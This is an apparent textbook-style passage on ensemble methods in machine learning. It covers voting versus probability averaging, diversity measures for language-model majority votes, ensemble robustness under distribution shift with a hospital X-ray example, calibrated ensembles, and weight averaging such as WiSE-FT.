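Diversity here is the expected ambiguity. For members with equal variance and correlation, it is (1 − r)(1 − 1/M)v, which gives 0.72 and 0.27 for the ten-member ensembles in the variance table. The same decomposition holds for cross-entropy and several other losses, as long as the ensemble combines its members in the way that matches the loss. When Wood and colleagues bagged trees of a fixed depth to predict house prices, the average bias and variance didn't change with the number of trees, and all of the improvement came from diversity.

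An engineer shouldn't necessarily make an ensemble's members as diverse as possible. If the members are of the same kind, diversity can't exceed their average variance, so very diverse members must also have high average variance. Wood and colleagues compared bagged networks of 20 hidden units with bagged networks of 100 on digit classification. The small networks were more diverse, but the large ones made the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were lower. Members of different kinds can also have different average predictions, and then the ensemble's bias is lower than the members' average bias.

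### When voting hurts

Many ensembles of classifiers vote instead of averaging probabilities. Suppose 11 members choose between two classes, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The vote is right when at least six members are right, which happens about 75% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 25% of the time. With 101 members, the two figures are about 98% and 2%.

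Under squared error, an ensemble can't do worse than its members do on average, because the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Right-or-wrong error isn't convex, so *Ensembles in machine learning* (Mattei, 2026) treats convex and nonconvex losses separately. In Domingos's terms, a larger vote moves closer to the main prediction and so removes variance, which reduces the error if the main prediction is right and increases it if the main prediction is wrong.

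A shift can have this effect on some patients but not on others. Suppose each of the 11 members is right for 80% of patients who can stand for their X-ray and for 40% of those X-rayed in bed, and that the members err independently within each group. The first hospital X-rays 10% of its patients in bed and the second 60%:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 76% | 56% |
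| Vote of 11 | 91% | 54% |

Voting raises accuracy by 15 percentage points at the first hospital but lowers it by 2 at the second, even though the average member at the second is still right more than half the time. So overall accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting helps. With three or more classes, a vote can be right even when fewer than half of the members are, because the wrong votes may be spread over several classes.

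The members of a real ensemble make correlated errors, which weakens both effects. If all 11 made the same mistakes, the vote would be exactly as accurate as one member.

The example also shows why disagreement can't predict the effect of voting. Two independent members disagree 48% of the time whether each is 60% accurate or 40% accurate, but voting raises accuracy by 15 points in the first case and lowers it by 15 in the second. Wood and colleagues proved that no combining rule avoids this problem, because under right-or-wrong error the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error always depends on the true labels.

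### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Neural ensembles usually average their members' predicted probabilities, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is convex in these probabilities, so the ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses. But the central prediction in the bias-variance decomposition of cross-entropy comes from averaging log-probabilities, so averaging probabilities can change the bias.

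Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles of Classifiers*, compare this with averaging in the dual space, where the ensemble averages log-probabilities in the same way as the central prediction. This gives the ensemble the same central prediction, and therefore the same bias, as a single member, and it never increases the variance.

In the earlier example, half of all networks gave a probability of pneumonia of 0.5 and half gave 0.001. The central prediction was about 0.03 and the plain average 0.25. An ensemble with very many members would output one of these two numbers every time, so it would have no variance. The cross-entropy is then:

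| | Average single network | Ensemble averaging log-probabilities | Ensemble averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 3.80 | 3.48 | 1.38 |
| Patient does not | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

If we treat each patient's label as certain, a single network's bias equals the loss of the ensemble that averages log-probabilities. Averaging probabilities instead lowers the bias from 3.48 to 1.38 for the patient with pneumonia and raises it from 0.03 to 0.29 for the other patient. The ensemble's loss is lower than a single network's for both patients, because the reduction in variance outweighs any increase in bias.

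Gupta and colleagues show that, with two members and two classes, averaging probabilities gives a lower loss than averaging log-probabilities if the members' probabilities for the true class add up to less than one. A single member that gives the true class a probability near zero can make the average of log-probabilities arbitrarily bad, but a very good member can improve it only by a limited amount.

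In tests on large image networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), averaging probabilities lowered the average bias on both datasets. Averaging probabilities and averaging log-probabilities reduced the variance by similar amounts, so averaging probabilities gave the lower total loss. On CIFAR-100, with ensembles of five, averaging log-probabilities was better for almost 85% of the images, but only by about 0.05. For the other 15%, it was worse by about 0.42, which was enough to make it worse overall.

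These tests used one training set and varied only the seeds, so the measured bias includes sampling variance, and some of the reduction in bias may have been a reduction in that variance. Averaging probabilities still seems the safer default when a member might assign high probability to a wrong class. The two methods also differed more in bias and variance as the researchers damaged the images more severely.

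### Diversity among language models

Engineers also combine large language models by majority vote, and some choose the models by measuring how diverse they are. Kim (2026) tested five diversity measures on 30 language models in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, using 356 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Kim formed all 31,900 groups of two to four models and compared each group's vote with its most accurate member.

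The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups of three. This rose to 19% when he chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. In every group, some member was right on questions that the best member got wrong, but voting seldom made use of this. One reason is that weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 75% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the best model.

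Kim then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the vote's gain over the best member (usually a loss), first without adjustment and then after controlling for the group's best and average accuracy. The results for groups of three were:

| Measure | Unadjusted | Controlling for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two models is wrong | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| Exactly one of two models is wrong (disagreement) | −0.67 | +0.29 |
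| Shared errors as a fraction of all questions that either gets wrong | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity (how rarely members fail together when one fails) | −0.54 | +0.05 |
| Both models are wrong | −0.45 | −0.43 |

Before the adjustment, diversity seems to be harmful and shared errors seem to help. For four of the five measures, the sign changes once accuracy is taken into account. An identity for any two models helps explain why:

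```
1 − average accuracy  =  share both get wrong  +  ½ × disagreement
```

High disagreement between models is partly a sign that they are weak. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of questions, while two that are each 60% accurate can disagree on up to 80%. In Kim's data, the best and average accuracy together explained 92% of the variation in how groups ranked by disagreement.

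The positive correlations after the adjustment aren't reliable evidence that diversity helps either. For the measure in the first row, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.09 when Kim allowed for curved relations with accuracy, and it was about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models. Only the correlation for the share of questions that both models get wrong kept the same sign in all of his main checks, ranging from about −0.18 to −0.57. It was also negative in a similar test with 29 models on another benchmark, TruthfulQA.

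The groups overlap heavily, since they all come from the same 30 models, and the study is correlational. Kim also used only questions for which every model gave a readable answer, and those questions were easier than the rest. The results still support choosing models for a vote by counting their shared errors rather than their disagreements. Counting shared errors requires labelled questions, and models that rarely fail together on those questions may fail together more often on data from a different distribution.

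## Are ensembles of similar models more robust to shift?

Ensembling models trained with the same recipe mainly reduces variance, so it should help most when a shift moves test inputs into regions where individual models' predictions vary a lot, such as those with little training data.

### More cells, more training data

Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove a result of this kind for ensembles that resemble random forests. Each member divides the input space into cells at random, without using the training data. For a new patient, the ensemble finds the patient's cell in each of the M partitions. It then averages the labels of the training patients in these cells, counting a training patient once for every cell the two share. (A random forest averages within each cell first, so a cell with one training patient counts as much as a cell with fifty.)

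The M cells overlap but don't coincide, so together they usually contain more training patients than any one of them. The error bound resembles the earlier one for a window of fixed width:

```
expected squared error at x  ≤  L² × average of (diameter of the widest cell)^(2b)
                                +  (K / n) × average of min( n, 1 / training mass in the M cells )

K  =  18 × M × noise variance  +  (true value at x)²
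```

The averages are over random partitions, and L and b describe the smoothness of the true function, as before. The first term bounds the bias, and the second bounds the variance and the risk that the cells contain no training patients. Adding a member can only increase the training mass in the cells, which helps most if single cells are sometimes very small.

With one input, the partition gives each patient a cell that extends a random distance to either side. Each distance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, where the engineer chooses λ. A cell has a 9.5% chance of extending to the right by less than a tenth of the mean distance. The chance that four independent cells all do so is 0.008%.

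Suppose the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the training inputs have density (a + 1)x^a, so they are rare near 0. The training mass between 0 and t is then t^(a+1). When a = 2, shortening a cell that starts at 0 to a tenth of its length cuts its training mass to a thousandth. For an ensemble of M members, Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly measure the severity of the shift by a "transfer discrepancy", the average of 1/(training mass in the M cells) over test inputs and partitions. They prove that it is infinite if M ≤ a. If M ≥ a + 2, which means at least four members when a = 2, the ensemble reaches the best possible rate, n^(−2b/(2b+a)), as long as M isn't extremely large.

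A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. About a share t of test inputs lie within t of 0. The chance that none of their M cells extends further than t to the right is about (λt)^M, and the cells then contain a training mass of about t^(a+1). Ignoring constants, these cases contribute the following to the average:

```
t × t^M / t^(a+1)  =  t^(M − a)
```

If M is larger than a, this shrinks as t goes to 0. Otherwise, smaller values of t keep adding at least as much as larger ones, so the average is infinite.

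A small ensemble doesn't necessarily fail when the discrepancy is infinite. The error bound is only an upper limit, and it stays finite because it caps 1/(training mass) at n. For a = 2 and two members, the same rough calculation shows that the capped average exceeds the level needed for the best rate by only a factor of about log n.

A single model with a window of fixed width, which Pathak and colleagues studied, reaches the same rate because its window is never tiny by chance. The theorem therefore helps explain why an ensemble of random trees is steadier than one tree, but it doesn't show that ensembles are more robust than other methods.

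The bound also gets worse for very large ensembles, because the widest cell tends to be wider when there are more cells. The bias term grows as (log M)^(2b), so with b = 1 it is 11 times as large for 100 members as for 4. The variance term contains a factor of M, which Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly acknowledge may be loose. The theorem covers regression under pure covariate shift, with partitions that don't depend on the data, whereas ordinary random forests use the labels to choose their splits.

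### Deep ensembles as the shift grows

For neural networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) examined both accuracy and whether a network is uncertain, as it should be, about inputs far from its training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), comparing ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods on image, text and advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they corrupted the images in 16 ways, at five levels of severity.

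The other methods included temperature scaling, which makes a trained network's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount chosen on held-out data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and averages the predictions over many passes. The table gives the median results over the shifted test sets. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes.

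| | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertising clicks, Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.366 |
| Advertising clicks, calibration error | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

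On both image datasets, ensembles were the most accurate method after the shift. Their advantage in calibration was largest when the images were heavily damaged. At the upper quartile of the CIFAR-10 results, the calibration error was 0.288 for a single network, 0.180 for a single network with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged images, but a correction chosen on those images was too small for badly damaged ones.

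An ensemble adjusts its confidence separately for each input. Suppose three networks estimate a patient's probability of pneumonia at 0.98, 0.98 and 0.10. Each is very confident, but their average is only 0.69. If all three estimates are 0.98, the average stays at 0.98. Networks tend to disagree more on damaged images, so averaging lowers confidence more on those images.

We can also use the Brier scores to estimate roughly how much of the error was seed variance. Under squared error, averaging ten networks that differ only in their seeds removes nine tenths of that variance. The median score on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.126, which implies a seed variance of about 0.14, or a third of a single network's error. On ImageNet the same calculation gives a tenth. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two methods may come from different kinds of damage. If they are about right, most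 of the error on damaged images is noise, bias or sampling variance, which training networks with more seeds can't remove. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, although going up to 50 still helped a little.

Ensembles weren't best on every test. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights had better Brier scores, but it was hard to train on larger problems. The advertising test simulated drift by replacing categories in the data with random ones. When more than 60% had changed, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble.

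The best method in a comparison can still be unreliable. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but even when confidence was at least 90%, fewer than 65% of predictions were right.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one of its members, so its advantage might come from size. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in a single network. When the images were moderately or heavily damaged, the wider network was no more accurate or better calibrated than the original.

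In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested effective robustness by asking whether an ensemble is more robust than a single network with the same in-distribution accuracy. They combined 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models from earlier studies with their own trained networks, and formed ensembles of four.

The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. For ImageNetV2, the new photographs described earlier, one line fit the errors of 93 single models and 274 ensembles with an R² of 0.995, as good as the fit for the single models alone. Given their in-distribution scores, the ensembles also had no advantage in Brier score or log loss.

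The results can be close, as they are for two pairs of models on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10, but its shifted images come from ImageNet.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18 networks | 94.3% | 86.1% (new CIFAR-10 images) |
| One wider network | 94.3% | 86.3% (new CIFAR-10 images) |
| Four VGG-11 networks | 93.4% | 67.9% (CINIC-10) |
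| One wider network | 94.3% | 68.8% (CINIC-10) |

The ensemble and the wider network improved on many of the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each one reduced the Brier score on every image, relative to a single ResNet-18. The two sets of reductions had a correlation of 0.81 before the shift and 0.76 after it.

Ensembles can still improve accuracy after a shift. On Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10, a network with 93% accuracy on the old images has about 84.5% on the new ones. If an ensemble scores 94.3% on the old images, the line predicts 86.7% on the new ones. An ensemble that matched this prediction would have zero effective robustness, but it would classify 2.2 percentage points more of the new images correctly than the single network.

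The wide network in Ovadia and colleagues' test doesn't contradict these results. They chose it by size, while Abe and colleagues matched models on accuracy, and doubling the width may not be enough to match ten networks. The shifts also differed, as Abe and colleagues relied mainly on natural ones. Under the heaviest artificial damage, single models no longer followed a clear line, though their results still overlapped heavily with those of ensembles.

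One possible exception was on the new CIFAR-10 images, where ensembles had a lower expected calibration error than one would predict from their in-distribution calibration. This advantage didn't appear on the other two pairs of datasets, or with a related measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

The hospital's choice is therefore largely about cost. If a larger network is available and just as accurate on held-out data, these results give little reason to expect the ensemble to do better at another hospital. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and point out that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. The results don't apply to random forests, whose members are much less accurate on their own.

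### What disagreement between members measures

Engineers often treat disagreement between the members as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. It does tend to be higher after a shift, but Abe and colleagues found that it adds surprisingly little to what a single network's probabilities already show. They used this identity, where p is a list of class probabilities:

```
uncertainty of p          =  1 − sum of the squared probabilities
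ensemble's uncertainty    =  average uncertainty of the members  +  variance between the members
```

Suppose one member gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance, summed over the two classes, is 0.08. The ensemble's probability is 0.7, and its uncertainty is 0.42.

Abe and colleagues compared images from before and after the shift for which the members were equally uncertain on average. In most tests, the variance between members was nearly the same for both sets of images. They found a few larger differences for particular networks on artificially damaged images, but no consistent pattern. So if a new hospital's X-rays make the members disagree more, the individual networks have probably become less confident too.

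A Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for an unknown function, behaves differently. In a small simulation, its variance was much higher outside the range of its training data than inside it, even among inputs with the same amount of noise. The members of a deep ensemble therefore aren't a good substitute for samples from a true Bayesian posterior.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer an explanation based on random-feature regression, the simplified network that Tripuraneni and colleagues also studied. All members learn from the same training set and differ only in their random hidden units. Each has more hidden units than there are training examples and is trained without a ridge penalty. They prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single network of infinite width.

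The equality holds at every input, so no covariate shift could make the two predict differently. Dern and colleagues also give a result for finite sizes. For example, an ensemble of ten networks with 10,000 hidden units each would, with high probability, predict almost the same as one network with 100,000. In a simulation with six training examples, they saw no difference between the average of 10,000 members and the infinitely wide network, although they note that extreme numerical conditions can break the equivalence.

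Under this theorem, the variance between members is the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide network. It measures how much widening the network would change the prediction, not how little training data there is near the input. This matches the image results, where ensembling and widening helped on many of the same images.

When each member has fewer hidden units than there are training examples, the ensemble acts more like a model with a ridge penalty, and its predictions differ from those of a large single model. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the difference was substantial for small members and shrank once they had more hidden units than examples. In neural networks, the change was similar but less sharp. The theorem covers only models whose hidden units stay random, so it is better evidence about why large ensembles and large networks are so alike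 than about how a particular image classifier will behave.

### Making the members disagree

If similar members make similar errors, one remedy is to train them to disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* by jointly training the members of nearly 600 ensembles with a loss term that rewarded or penalised differences between their predictions.

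Rewarding differences between members improved ensembles of small networks, as it does for decision trees. It harmed ensembles of larger networks such as ResNet-18, because the members lost more accuracy than the extra diversity could make up for. Penalising differences did little harm to ensembles of large networks and sometimes improved them.

They attribute this to large networks being right and confident about most inputs. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99. Neither probability can rise much, so the members can differ only if one falls. If one drops to 0.79, the average is 0.89 and the cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.12. If both members instead start at 0.5, they can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the average. Rewarding disagreement therefore harms predictions that were already good the most.

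The study's conclusions are about predictive performance in general, not about shift. Large networks are less often both right and confident after a severe shift, so forcing diversity might do less harm there. But an engineer usually has no shifted data for choosing how much diversity to force, and too much would lower accuracy on ordinary patients. Abe and colleagues recommend using better ensemble members, even if they are less diverse.

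### Ensembles and shortcut features

The results on image benchmarks mostly come from shifts where in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy well. Shortcut features can make that prediction unreliable, and an ensemble's out-of-distribution accuracy can then be much higher or lower than predicted.

In the earlier example, runs that followed the shadow on the lung scored 90% at the second hospital and runs that followed the emergency-ward marker scored 10%. If several runs vote, the ensemble follows whichever rule most of its members learned:

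| Share of runs that follow the shadow | One run, average | Vote of 11, average | Vote of 101, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 70% | 88% |
| 40% | 42% | 30% | 12% |

All these classifiers score 90% at the first hospital, so held-out accuracy can't show whether voting will help. If every classifier predicts from the marker, voting won't change the predictions.

In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested ensembles on a task with a shortcut whose difficulty could be adjusted. The networks had to recognise handwritten digits placed on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of N photographs, so a network could get every answer right by memorising the backgrounds, which was easier when N was small. One test paired the training photographs with the wrong digits, and another used new photographs.

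| Photographs per digit | Backgrounds in the test | One small network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Old, on the wrong digits | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Old, on the wrong digits | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With very few photographs per digit, nearly every prediction followed the background, and ensembling didn't help. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91%. Ensembling helped most between these extremes, where training runs probably differed in how much they relied on the background. With eight photographs per digit, the share of predictions that matched the misleading background fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. This share measures only the combined prediction, not whether any single member relied less on the background.

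The large gain on new photographs may arise because a background that no network has seen pushes each member towards a different wrong digit, and averaging cancels much of these errors. An old photograph paired with the wrong digit instead pushes every member that memorised it towards the same answer. But the new photographs change the inputs as well as removing the shortcut, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

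The benefit depended heavily on the loss function. The results above are for squared error. With cross-entropy, which is more commonly used, and eight photographs per digit, a single network scored about 38% on the old photographs and an ensemble of eight scored about 37%. The largest gain with cross-entropy at any N was 5.3 points.

Hidayat also compared an ensemble of two medium-sized networks with one larger network with about as many weights as the two combined. With 16 photographs per digit, the larger network was 25.4 points more accurate on the misleading backgrounds (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 42.5). This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' view that an ensemble may have no advantage over a bigger network, but it's a weak test of ensembles, since there is little averaging with only two members. Hidayat also excluded runs of these networks that scored below 90% in-distribution.

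Larger networks weren't generally safer in this experiment either. With eight photographs per digit, the small network scored 71.3%, while single medium and larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6%. The small network may have been unable to memorise the 80 backgrounds. The data are artificial and the shortcut always works in training, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to hospital data.

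### Ensembles from one training run

Training several copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute, so engineers have looked for ways to build ensembles with less. Abe and colleagues' 2022 comparison included dropout and networks that contain several smaller ones. These ensembles also fell on the same line as single models.

A recent version, *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026), freezes the weights of a pretrained model and trains only small additions to them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an addition of rank 8 has 16,000 weights, while the layer itself has a million. ST-LoRA saves several versions of these additions during one training run and uses them as the ensemble's members. The task was to label every pixel in photographs of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops.

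Farag and colleagues report that their ensemble was competitive in calibration under shift with one that saves full copies of the model, and that it used much less storage and computation. The full-copy ensemble also came from a single training run, so the comparison doesn't show that their ensemble matches ten independently trained networks. The members of their ensemble also share the same pretrained weights, so averaging them can't remove the variance due to the pretraining seed, which was the more important seed in Yang and Park's experiment.

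## Does combining different models, or averaging their weights, do more?

Averaging can't remove an error that all members of an ensemble share, such as one caused by relying on the emergency-ward marker. An ensemble might do better if its members relied on different features, for example one on the marker and another on the shadow on the lung. The hospital would then have to choose each member's weight, but it has labelled data only from before the shift.

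### A standard and a robust classifier

Training methods that make a classifier more robust often lower its accuracy on the original distribution. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tested whether one standard and one robust classifier together could avoid this tradeoff. Their recipe has three steps, none of which uses data from after the shift:

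1. Make the standard classifier's probabilities more or less extreme until its average confidence on held-out in-distribution data equals its accuracy there.
2. Do the same for the robust classifier.
3. Average the two classifiers' probabilities.

Most of the classifiers came from earlier studies, which had made them robust in different ways. Some robust classifiers ignored inputs such as a satellite image's coordinates. Others were made by training only the last layer of a pretrained network. For ImageNet, the robust classifier was CLIP, a model trained on images and text that can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "photo of an apple".

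The table gives the averages over nine datasets with eleven natural shifts, and three of the individual results. In Landcover, models classify types of land from satellite measurements, and the shift is from the rest of the world to Africa. In Cropland, the shift is from three US states to two others. Entity-30 has 30 broad categories of object, with different kinds of object in each category after the shift.

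| | Standard | Robust | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, before the shift | 88.7% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| Average, after the shift | 65.2% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Landcover, before | 76.9% | 72.7% | 77.2% |
| Landcover, after | 55.7% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Cropland, before | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Cropland, after | 85.6% | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| Entity-30, before | 93.6% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Entity-30, after | 60.7% | 63.2% | 64.7% |

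The mixed ensemble has two members, so it is fairer to compare it with an ensemble of two classifiers of the same kind, as Kumar and colleagues did on six datasets. After the shift, average accuracy was 76.5% for the mixed ensemble, 76.2% for two robust classifiers and 68.8% for two standard ones. Before the shift, the figures were 91.8%, 89.7% and 90.7%. Mixing therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy of two robust classifiers after the shift. Its main benefit was recovering the in-distribution accuracy lost through robust training.

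### What calibration contributes

Suppose the standard classifier gives a patient a 0.8 probability of pneumonia and the robust one gives 0.1. The average is 0.45, so the ensemble predicts "no pneumonia". If the standard classifier is overconfident and outputs 0.99 instead of 0.8, the average rises to 0.545 and the ensemble predicts pneumonia, with no new information about the patient. Large networks are often overconfident, to a degree that depends on how they were trained, so an uncalibrated ensemble can give one member too much influence.

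Across the study's 14 test sets, including three artificial shifts, calibration raised average accuracy after the shift from 73.1% to 74.7%. The gain was 7.4 points on DomainNet, where the classifiers were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, but only 0.1 to 1.3 points on six other datasets.

Choosing the members' weights to maximise in-distribution accuracy did worse than equal weights, with an average accuracy of 72.1% after the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, tuning the weights lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 64.0%. Tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs favours the fine-tuned classifier, which is much more accurate on them than CLIP without fine-tuning but less accurate on drawings.

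Calibrating the classifiers on the first hospital's data doesn't make them calibrated at the second. In the study, the average calibration error rose from 1.6% to 11.3% for the standard classifiers and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust ones. On Landcover, the standard classifier was more confident than the robust one after the shift, but about 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still did slightly better there than either classifier alone.

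### When the combination fails

Kumar and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model. The two classifiers' outputs are independent within each class, and the classes are equally common. Bayes' theorem then says that the best way to combine two calibrated classifiers is to multiply their odds. (In the experiments, averaging probabilities was a bit more reliable after a shift.) What happens after the shift depends on the features that only the standard classifier uses:

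- If they disappear and the standard classifier's output becomes neutral, the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust classifier.
- If both classifiers' evidence becomes weaker by the same factor, the ensemble is still the best combination of the two.
- If the standard classifier's features now point to the wrong class, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of its members.

A classifier's output doesn't necessarily become neutral when the feature it uses disappears. Suppose the second hospital doesn't mark its X-rays. At the first hospital, 95% of patients without a marker had no pneumonia, so a classifier that uses only the marker gives every new patient a probability of 0.05. A classifier that uses the shadow gives 0.85 when there is a shadow. The average is then 0.45, so the ensemble predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone and is right for half the patients, while the shadow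 classifier alone is right for 85%.

The study's three artificial shifts, one of which uses the Waterbirds images, all reverse a shortcut. On these shifts, the robust classifiers averaged 83% accuracy in their worst group, and the standard classifiers averaged 61%. The study's overall averages imply about 75% for the ensembles. If a hospital knows that a shortcut will reverse, it should therefore use the robust classifier alone.

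### Can unreliable features cancel out?

The ensemble in the last example suffers because one of its members relies on a shortcut. But if the members rely on many different shortcuts, their mistakes may cancel. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give the example of a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. The test photograph shows a brown dog on grass:

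| Score for | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models misclassify the dog, but their average is right because both give "dog" a substantial probability and each favors a different wrong class. This can't happen when an ensemble averages probabilities for only two classes. If both members give pneumonia a probability below one half, the average is also below one half.

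Lin and colleagues also analyse a model with three classes. Each classifier adds up the votes of two reliable features and three unreliable ones. After the shift, an unreliable feature becomes random with probability p, so it points to any particular wrong class with probability p/3. If the two classifiers have no features in common, their average uses four reliable features and six unreliable ones. Ignoring ties, a single classifier errs when all three of its unreliable features point to the same wrong class, while the average errs only when at least five of its six do. With p = 0.9 and ties broken at random, a single classifier errs 13.5% of the time and the average 2.7%. Lin and colleagues' formula implies 8.1% for the single classifier, which seems to count too few of the ties, but the average still errs less often.

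They tested the idea on images of digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit perfectly in training. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights learned to use different patches. In a mild version of the shift, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. In the most severe version, they scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. When there was only one coloured patch, both networks relied on it and the ensemble gained little.

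Whether ordinary ensembles help against shortcuts therefore depends partly on how many shortcuts there are. The emergency-ward marker is like the single patch. Hospital data may also contain dozens of weaker cues, such as scanner type or the position of the patient's arms, and an ensemble has a better chance of averaging those out. But combining a model with one that has learned no reliable features can still give worse results than using the better model alone.

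Some methods train classifiers to fit the same labels but disagree on unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that these methods are sensitive to which unlabelled data they use, and that diversity alone doesn't lead efficiently to good predictions after a shift. The learning algorithm also needs a built-in preference for the right kind of feature. Otherwise, there may be many ways for the classifiers to disagree, few of which involve a relevant feature such as the shadow on the lung.

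### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Weight averaging avoids the extra computation that an ensemble needs at prediction time. It produces a single network in which each parameter is the mean of that parameter across several trained networks. The engineer still has to train all of those networks.

It isn't obvious that this should work. Consider two tiny networks with two hidden units, where max(0, z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

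```
network A:  first unit  max(0, x),  output weight 1;   second unit  max(0, −x),  output weight −1
network B:  the same two units in the opposite order
```

Both networks output x for every input x. But averaging their input weights, 1 and −1, gives 0, and so does averaging their output weights, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Networks trained from different random starting points may differ in this way, even if they have learned the same function.

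Averaging weights works when the networks are close together in weight space. Near the average, a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights, so the members' deviations from the average cancel and the averaged network predicts nearly the same as an ordinary ensemble of the members. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) states that the remaining difference is proportional to the square of the largest distance between a member and the average. Halving the distances therefore cuts the difference to about a quarter. In practice, the networks can usually be farther apart as long as accuracy stays high everywhere on the straight line between them, which tends to be true when they all start from the same pretrained weights.

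WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, averages the weights of a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version of it. Lin and colleagues list its results for CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, together with those of their own variant, BANG:

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
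| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 57.3% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 73.1% | 79.7% | 58.9% | 64.9% |

WiSE-FT is more accurate than both of its members in every column. It also correctly classifies many shifted images that both members get wrong, as with the brown dog.

BANG deals with the same problem as Kumar and colleagues' calibration step. On one difficult test set, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time but its confidence averaged above 70%, so its mistakes had too much influence on the average. Rescaling its outputs doesn't help because WiSE-FT averages weights, not outputs. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model with softened labels and with blends of pairs of training images, both of which discourage overconfidence. Dividing the fine-tuned weights by a constant worked nearly as well, which suggests that most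 of BANG's improvement comes from balancing the two models' confidence.

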